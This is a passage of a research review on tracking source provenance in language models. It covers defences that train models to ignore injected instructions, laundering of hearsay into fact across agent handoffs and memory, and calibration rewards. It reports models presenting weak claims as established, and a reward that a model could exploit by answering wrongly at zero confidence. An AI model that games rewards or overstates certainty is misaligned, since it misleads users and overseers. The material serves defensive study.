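### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues add these components to finished models in two stages of training. The first uses 105,000 ordinary labelled examples, including conversations, exam questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two extra penalties push the operator's and user's origin vectors toward right angles to each other and make the operator's vector longer than the user's. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, 40% of which contain an inserted instruction labelled Ring 3. Each of these is paired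 with a copy that lacks the instruction but has the same correct answer, which trains the model to ignore the insertion.

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B followed inserted instructions.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned without origin components | Provenance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Text classification | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
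| Text classification, smaller set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Mathematics problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement here. The origin components helped more with Mistral 7B, which followed 17.8% of the instructions in the larger classification set after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.03% with the components. The smaller set is weak evidence because it appears to have only 58 cases (its percentages are all multiples of 1/58). A score of 8.6% is therefore five cases, and a model that would fail 5% of the time could still have scored zero.

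When the researchers set the attention penalties to zero after training, Llama followed 68% to 90% of the inserted instructions, far more than the original model. They conclude that the penalties account for most of the model's resistance to these instructions. That is true of the finished model, which had learned to rely on the penalties, but the results for ordinary fine-tuning show that a model can learn to resist most of these instructions without them.

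To measure usefulness, the researchers had another model compare each modified model's answers to 805 everyday requests with the original model's answers. A score of 50% means equal quality. Llama scored 48.8%, Qwen2.5 7B 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%. When they skipped the first training stage, Llama's score dropped to 28.7%, although it resisted inserted instructions just as well.

This comparison doesn't test how well the model uses retrieved documents, where performance should suffer most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate Ring 3 text as thoroughly as an unwanted instruction. Their training examples put only the inserted instruction in Ring 3 and the document around it in Ring 2. A real application can label a page as coming from the web, but it can't identify which sentence somebody inserted. Putting the whole page in Ring 3 would leave the model barely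 able to read the text it is supposed to summarise, while putting it in Ring 2 would remove the protection. The near-zero rates probably depend on separating inserted instructions from the surrounding document, which most retrieval systems can't do. The researchers suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, which would require someone to decide which documents to trust.

### Rotating the data instead of hiding it

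*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the origin of each token without restricting attention. It treats each token as either instruction or data, and rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation acts on pairs of numbers, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original, so normalisation doesn't weaken the mark. It is also at right angles to the original, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Of the eight angles the researchers tried on one model, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

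The ASIDE researchers fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained unwanted instructions. To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, they took extra instructions that it follows when they appear among its instructions, and measured the share it ignores when they appear in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models trained with markers and a written explanation of which text was instructions and which was data. On average, it cut the rate at which models followed inserted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Usefulness mostly stayed the same, except that on one of the two measures, the share of legitimate instructions Mistral carried out fell from 45% to 25%.

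The rotation itself contributes to this resistance. When the researchers used unrotated vectors for an inserted instruction, the model followed it almost twice as often.

An older method adds a learned vector to data tokens, much like Zhang and colleagues' origin embedding. Zverev and colleagues found that it brought no consistent improvement. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about the level found in an ordinary model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) instead adds a label vector at every layer. In the paper's hardest test, Llama 3.1 8B followed 77% of unwanted instructions when trained with markers, 20% with a label vector at the input only, and 11% with one at every layer. For a Qwen model, Kariyappa and Suh had to make the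 initial label vectors five times larger because the model's internal vectors were much bigger. This supports Zhang and colleagues' reason for including a scale.

### Can an ordinary transformer recover the origin?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can give an ordinary transformer perfect protection. Part of their proof concerns guessing the origin of a text from the model's representation of it. If trusted and untrusted origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

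error = ½ × (1 − *TV*).

*TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose a representation can take only two forms, A and B, and 90% of trusted tokens but 20% of untrusted tokens have form A. The distance is then 0.7. The best rule is to call A trusted and B untrusted, which is wrong for 10% of trusted tokens and 20% of untrusted ones, or 15% overall, the same figure the formula gives.

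The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the distance is below 1. It is below 1 for raw token vectors, because a word has the same vector wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues compared the tokens in collections of operators' instructions with those in 50,000 user messages and found that the two distributions overlapped by 52% to 55%. The best guess about a single token's source would therefore be wrong about 26% or 27% of the time.

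After the first layers, the word "the" in an operator's instructions no longer has the same vector as "the" in an email, since each has absorbed information from the words around it. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of vectors from different sources still overlap in these layers. To support this, they measured another kind of distance in Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But this distance can be small even when two distributions don't overlap, if they lie close together. They also averaged each text into a single vector, and their two collections of texts differed in subject and style as well as origin.

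Zverev and colleagues' probing results suggest otherwise. In ordinary models, a simple classifier could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers, even though half of the test examples had another instruction as their data. Reliable separation need not be perfect, so the assumption may still be true, but the overlap could be small.

The assumption isn't needed when exactly the same input could have come from either origin, because the representations are then identical, as Kawada and Kellis point out for transcripts. Applications can prevent many such cases by reserving the markers and removing them from external text. How much the representations still overlap after that has to be measured in experiments.

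The rest of the proof is that training on finitely many examples can't guarantee the right behavior for every possible way of encoding a text, which is true of nearly everything a network learns. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often a system will fail. An error rate of one in a billion would be consistent with it. Pant and colleagues agree that imperfect defenses are still worthwhile.

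Their result doesn't apply to several kinds of architecture:

- separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, with a restricted connection between them;
- attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from reaching the computation that controls the system's actions;
- a program outside the model that decides which actions to allow;
- permanent origin tags that no text can overwrite.

They cite ASIDE as an early example of such tags. The theorem doesn't rule out perfect protection for models with these tags, but it doesn't guarantee it either. A probe could identify ASIDE's data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, so the models had the information about origin, but they still followed 36% of the inserted instructions on one benchmark. An outside program that blocks mail the user hasn't approved doesn't depend on the model recognising inserted instructions.

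### Authority and reliability need separate labels

Even perfect labels of this kind would not help a model decide between 1932 and 1923. A developer could move a trusted encyclopedia from Ring 3 to Ring 2, but any instruction a vandal wrote into an article would then have the same standing as the user's instructions.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats every message as having an instruction component, which conveys how the model should behave, and a data component, which the model processes without acting on it. An authority label should govern the instruction component, and a reliability label should govern the data component.

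Adding more levels of authority would not produce a reliability scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, put up to 12 privilege levels into prompts as text, and the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly. Only the order of the levels matters in their scheme, but the distances between levels also matter for reliability, because a source that is 90% reliable should easily outweigh one that is 60% reliable but only slightly outweigh one that is 89% reliable.

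### Lowering trust without hiding the text

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to a graded version of the attention penalty. It multiplies the attention each document receives by a credibility score between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the credibility score to the attention score. A credibility of 0.5 adds −0.69, while the penalty of −5 in the bridge example corresponds to a credibility of 0.007.

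A transformer computes attention in many parallel units called heads. Deng and colleagues used 100 trial questions to identify the heads that contributed most to wrong answers, and changed only those. They then gave Llama 3 8B four Wikipedia passages and one false document for each question, with credibility scores from GPT-3.5.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No credibility scores | 16.0% | 36.8% |
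| Scores written in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| Attention reduced in selected heads | 30.7% | 62.2% |

Reducing attention to false documents worked better than removing them. With perfect credibility scores, it raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 36.9%, compared with 33.1% for the four good passages alone. The researchers suspect that some false documents helped by naming the right answer in order to deny it. Changing every head instead of the selected ones cut accuracy from 36.9% to 22.4%. Designs like the Provenance-Aware Transformer may have the same problem, because their penalties apply in every head.

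The method still doesn't represent how likely a source is to be right. It rescales the credibility scores so that the least credible document in each set gets 0 and the most credible gets 1. A document that scores 9 out of 10 gets no attention in the selected heads if the others score 10. Attention also controls how much information the model takes from a document, which is different from how much credence the document's claims deserve. If a source is usually wrong on yes-or-no questions, its answer should count as evidence for the opposite answer, but no positive attention weight can have that effect. When a user asks what the hoax site says, the model needs to read all of it.

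The model could instead leave attention unchanged and put the reliability into the token's vector. None of these studies tested this, but its components already exist. The model could add a learned vector multiplied by log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), the weight a source of reliability *r* has in a yes-or-no vote, which is negative if the source is usually wrong.

As with the tags in the fine-tuning experiments, the model would learn to use this label only if it helped predict the right answers. Suppose a document labelled 90% dates the bridge to 1932, one labelled 60% dates it to 1923, and no other year is possible. The model should give 1932 a probability of 86%. If the trainers swap the labels and leave the text unchanged, the target for 1932 should become 14%. Other questions would ask what each document says, and their answers should stay the same after the swap. A third group of questions would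 check that the model ignores instructions in external documents at every level of reliability.

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes a simpler training method, in which the model's input includes a credibility level for each document. Deng and colleagues' method outperformed a model trained this way. A level written as text is also easier to fake than a vector that only the application can set.

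### Who would assign the labels

Applications can assign authority labels mechanically, but reliability labels require judgement. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* assigns its fixed scores by type of source. In a test with 120 health documents, this raised the precision of the top five search results from 0.48 to 0.72. But the test depended on the assumption that the metadata would reveal which sources had low credibility. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read the documents and score them, so a well-written falsehood could get a high score, and the label would then fail the forgery test. Scores based on a source's track record are harder to influence through wording.

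But a football club's page needs one label for kick-off times and another for news about its manager. Software would have to read the sentences to tell the two apart, so their wording could again affect the label, though only by changing which of the club's scores applies.

A reliability score can't show whether texts were copied from the same source, so the label would also need a field that identifies the original source, with the same value for every copy.

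All of these labels are attached to the tokens that enter the model. The four-ring scheme gives everything the assistant writes the assistant's label, so its summary of a hoax site already lacks the external label before another agent reads it.

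## Whether source information survives summaries and handoffs between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, and often passes its results to other agents. The next agent usually sees only what the previous one wrote. Origin labels don't carry over to a summary, so the summary or a record sent with it must include anything a later agent needs to know about the source.

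### From witness to answer

Suppose Mira sees a crack in a bridge and tells Tom, who posts about it on a local forum. A blogger reads his post and repeats the claim. A search agent then summarises the post and the blog for a second agent, which answers a user's question.

| Who | How they know | What they write | What they may assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Saw the crack | "The bridge is cracked" | The crack, as a fact |
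| Tom | Heard it from Mira | "Mira says the bridge is cracked" | That Mira reports a crack |
| Blogger | Read Tom's post | "The bridge is reportedly cracked" | An unconfirmed report |
| Search agent | Read the post and the blog | "Two local sources report a crack" | An unconfirmed report |
| Answering agent | Read the summary | "The bridge is cracked, as several sources confirm" | An unconfirmed report |

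The last column follows the policy in *LaunderBench*. An agent may plainly assert what it observed directly. It may assert testimony, a report from someone who established the fact directly, with attribution. It may assert hearsay, a report that passed through someone who did not establish the fact, only with a hedge.

The search agent's summary is literally true, but it leaves out that both pages depend on Mira. The answering agent then changes "report" to "confirm". Even a careful model in its place couldn't tell from the summary that the two sources are really one.

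### Reading the chain

*LaunderBench* tests three decisions separately: reading the chain, setting the limit and keeping to it. The researchers tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family in June and July 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

For the first decision, the models read about a fact that passed through up to six people and had to label how each person knew it. The researchers presented each chain either as shuffled sentences or as a plain list of who told whom. The table shows how many of 60 hearsay reports each model mislabeled as first-hand testimony.

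| Model | Shuffled sentences | List of links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Listing the links in the chain helped GPT-4.1 and Haiku but made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini perform much worse, so a model can be given the whole chain and still misread it.

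The two Qwen models never promoted hearsay, but they labelled first-hand testimony as hearsay. Small open models made the same mistake in a harder test with more natural prose and a rival chain that gave a different answer. Five of them recognised at most 20% of the testimony because they called nearly everything hearsay. The researchers attribute this apparent caution to trouble following the label definitions.

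An early prompt defined "told" as hearing something from a specific named person, so the models applied the term to every relay with a name. The researchers at first mistook this effect of their wording for a limit on what models can do.

### Deciding what the chain supports

For the second decision, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios about invented subjects. In one, four authoritative-looking pages state that "Karneth bronze" melts at 924°C, but all four cite a blogger who melts scrap in his garage and admits he has no data. The model receives all five pages and the citations between them. The model "launders" the claim if it presents the figure as established. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control version, in which independent records, such as a laboratory report, support the same claim.

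A model could pass this test by noticing the blogger's admission, without following any citations. The researchers therefore wrote another 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The two scenarios in each pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages trace back to one origin or two. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model called established.

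| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
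| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citations. Haiku and Sonnet did well on the weak origins because the wording of those pages made the weakness clear. Relying on such wording is a poor defence against deliberate falsehoods, because someone planting a false claim won't label it a guess.

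The six models that laundered most often justified 79% of their laundered answers by citing agreement among several sources. But when one page had an editor's note saying the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model in the table laundered more than 4% of the claims. These models could apply a conclusion about the sourcing when it was written out for them.

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. Among the reasoning models the researchers added later, the laundering rate was 0% for gpt-5-mini and 32% for o4-mini. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its rate only from 96% to 89%. Its rate was 97% to 99% with standard prompts from LangChain, Haystack and LlamaIndex, three toolkits for building applications on language models. The researchers also ran gpt-researcher, an agent that plans its own searches, on a simulated search engine. It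 never retrieved the claim's weak original source, and it laundered the claim in all 60 reports with GPT-4o-mini and in four with Haiku.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models that laundered most averaged 67% on the main set, which Opus wrote, but 31% on a set by o3 and 39% on one by Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the same models still did badly. The benchmark also includes every citation, while real pages often copy without acknowledgement. In a small test on 20 documented cases of circular reporting, such as the "Brazilian aardvark" (a made-up name for the coati), GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the claims as established and Opus presented one. Opus had learned in training that some of the claims were false, so its result doesn't show how well it reads citations.

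### Keeping the limit in later text

In the third test, a model reads the pages and writes a short briefing, then answers the question from the briefing alone. GPT-4o lost most of the source information at this step. When asked to label the sourcing, it identified 97 of the 100 weak origins, but when it answered from its own briefing, it described 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its label to the briefing reduced that number to three. Labels helped GPT-4o-mini much less (96 to 73) because it had identified only 23 weak origins.

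The researchers then had Opus write the briefings and labels for four OpenAI models. These models called none of the 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. When Opus described the sourcing in its own prose instead, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the well-supported ones, because Opus sometimes added unnecessary caveats.

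The answering models relied on wrong labels as readily as on correct ones. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels, it marked 41 weak origins as independent sources, and the four answering models called the claim established in 159 of 164 answers. A handoff therefore needs a competent labeller. The original labels also had no option for one good source that other pages repeat, as with the reprinted agency story. The researchers have since added a count of independent sources. They tested only handoffs with a single claim, whereas a real research report may contain dozens.

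Ordinary rewriting also changes how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Another model judged the changes, and human judges agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are imprecise, but the tendency to raise certainty is probably real.

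Longer chains of model calls lose the sources themselves. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of 26 details survived. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotes and attributions disappeared early. The instruction accounts for some of this loss, since keeping a budget rather than a hedge can be a reasonable way to follow it. Yet human readers rated text from such chains as more credible than the originals.

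### Finding the text behind an answer

If the system has saved what each agent read, software can trace an answer back to part of that text. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) describe one such tool, BLIP, in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. BLIP looks for a small part of the input that makes the same model give the same answer. Unlike methods that trace answers to training data, it needs no access to the model's weights or training text. One intended use is helping journalists check the names of police officers that a model has extracted from a 35-page case file.

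BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the model gives its original answer again. If this takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to a faster search. It then tries deleting sentences, keeping each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged, until removing any single remaining sentence would change it.

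The passages BLIP returned reproduced the answer 100% of the time on five sets of questions. The best alternative, asking GPT-4o to list the supporting sentences, did so 74% of the time on average. BLIP's score is perfect by design, because it returns a passage only after checking that it reproduces the answer. The more impressive results are that the passages contained only 3% to 11% of the text on average, and that finding them cost only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. On questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer, BLIP returned exactly those rows at least 96% of the time, while no other method exceeded 83%.

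The guarantee covers only what the model does with the passage. The answer may still be false, and a person might not draw it from the same sentences. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model asked when a paper was published can reproduce the right year from an entry for a different paper in the reference list. If the question asks for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, BLIP may return only the 3. A model that learned the answer in training may repeat it whatever BLIP deletes, so the remaining text may be irrelevant.

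Searching for the smallest sufficient passage can also remove information a reader needs to judge a source. In the bridge example, BLIP could delete the blog and keep Tom's post, or delete an admission that the claim was a guess, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. It would also delete a second, independent witness's account. Lin and colleagues' extension finds several sufficient passages but doesn't establish whether they are independent. BLIP is also limited to the text the model received. Running it on the answering agent would lead to the search agent's summary, so someone would have to run it again on the search agent to reach the forum.

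### What an agent's memory has to store

Many agents save notes for later sessions, which is another kind of handoff. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations. In every test, both turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator into a definite fact, while a store that kept the original words never did.

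Kwon then gave five models a false note about Alice's access rights and asked them to approve or refuse her requests. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which approved 47%. Falsely attributing it to the "system of record" made no clear difference for any model. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, the approval rate fell to between 0% and 40%, but with "reportedly", the word the blogger used, it stayed at 81% for four of the models.

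Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's notes only reduced wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect effect of labels in *LaunderBench*. The results probably differ because the LaunderBench prompt included instructions to consider the label and state how well established the claim was, while Kwon's agents had to work out what the tag meant for a request. An explicit instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then refused to decide even when the note was correct. Instructing the extraction model to keep hedges worked better, cutting wrong approvals from 45% to 10%. Giving the agents an accurate staff directory to check against also worked better.

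A note about the bridge would need at least the following fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "The bridge is reportedly cracked" | Keeps the hedge |
| Source and how it knew | A blogger, by hearsay | Limits what an agent may assert |
| First known origin | Mira | Lets software count her once |
| Earlier entries it came from | Tom's post | Finds what to correct if Mira was wrong |
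| Changes and dates | Summarised by the search agent on May 3 | Shows where the wording changed |
| Signature | A code computed by the software | Exposes later tampering |

Several systems from 2026 store much of this source information. *MemLineage* (2026) records each entry's writer, trust level, time and the entries it came from, then signs the whole record. The signature proves that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but not that the record was correct.

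*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) stores the source and trust level where the model writing the note can't edit them. A claim in a summary gets no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a note may trigger a payment, but it would be bad for estimating whether a claim is true. Suppose an archive that is right 90% of the time and a travel site that is right 60% of the time independently choose the same date from two possibilities. The odds that the date is correct are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. Taking the lower score would give 60%, so adding the travel site's evidence would make the system less confident than it was with the archive alone.

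Keeping the source with a note lets an agent check its work. But *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), also by Kwon, found that an agent with only part of the source may confidently add up an incomplete list unless the note records that something is missing.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that stores an origin, a time and a link to the evidence with each item, and lets an answer cite only items that the agent has opened. This prevents citations of sources that don't exist, but it can't ensure that a cited item influenced the answer. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, but these benchmarks test whether an agent can recall earlier conversations, so a system could do well on them and still confuse one source with another.

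Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, examined 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that covers the complete chain from source to final action. *BLADE* (2026) covers part of that chain by auditing handoffs in the records of failed multi-agent tasks. In runs of one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, it flagged misused information in 70% of the audited handoffs into the step that decided the failure, compared with 4% of those into earlier steps. Checking more handoffs didn't necessarily identify the deciding step more accurately, so an auditor may be able to focus on a few.

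## Training models to state calibrated confidence

In the tests of agents' notes, "probably" prevented many wrong approvals and "reportedly" prevented hardly any. An agent could instead write that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, which would be less ambiguous and which the next agent could use in a calculation. This helps only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims marked 70% are true. Developers can train models to state calibrated numbers, and the training works well on the kinds of question it covers, but the numbers don't show where a belief came from.

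### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. For example, a date with only a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score it below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

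Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training affects whether the model guesses in such cases or answers "I don't know". Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, it rewards guessing, just as the benchmarks do.

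Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 70% sure would lose two points on average by answering. This grading encourages a model to answer only when it is sure enough, but doesn't require it to say how sure it is.

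### A reward for stating the right number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, with each answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

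*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best number to state is the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
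|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Under RLCR, a model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is correct receives an average reward of *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, which a model could exploit by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. RLCR gives such answers a reward of zero.

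Other proper scoring rules can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest one. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared gap, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence scores zero.

RLCR still gives models an incentive to guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.01, which is more than the zero for not answering. But the guess now comes with a low confidence score, which a user or another program can use to decide whether to rely on the answer.

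### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs, and answering it normally required combining two of them. The researchers removed one of these two from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence.

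They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points. They also tested the models on six question sets that they hadn't used in this training, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
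|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the error compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the remaining gap averaged 21 points, which is still large. If a model is overconfident by that much, its answers are right only about 49% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

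Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on five other sets, though accuracy on those five sets was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward. A version first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis had a lower calibration error on the five sets (0.18), but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

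A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62.1% of the time on HotpotQA would have no calibration error if it gave every answer a confidence of 62.1%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, which is only somewhat better. If we pick one of RLCR's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

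Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question. When only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should total no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks, so the model could be confident in two contradictory answers. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

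### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often released models guess when they don't know a fact. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 private questions once, without tools such as web search. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

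The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | November | 59% |
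| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | October | 4% |

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Argon guessed wrong on only about 2% of all questions, but it answered just 48% correctly. On an older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

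Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined index, on which Carbon scored 54, Opus 48 and Argon 46. The scores are consistent with subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If that is the formula, Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and declined the rest. Opus scored higher than Argon even though its hallucination rate was 12 times as high. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer is the same as Kalai and colleagues' grading with a threshold of 50%.

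The choice of questions also affects the rate. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon. The rate fell to 4% on the current version of the question set. For that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Rates from different versions are therefore not comparable.

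The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it counts a wrong answer the same whether the model assigned it a 60% or a 5% probability of being correct, and it leaves out lucky guesses. The models also work without documents, so the rate doesn't show how they handle sources.

Still, AA-Omniscience counts toward a prominent ranking, the firm's overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main rankings still rewarded guessing, so this is a small step in the direction they wanted.

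### Confident answers that give way

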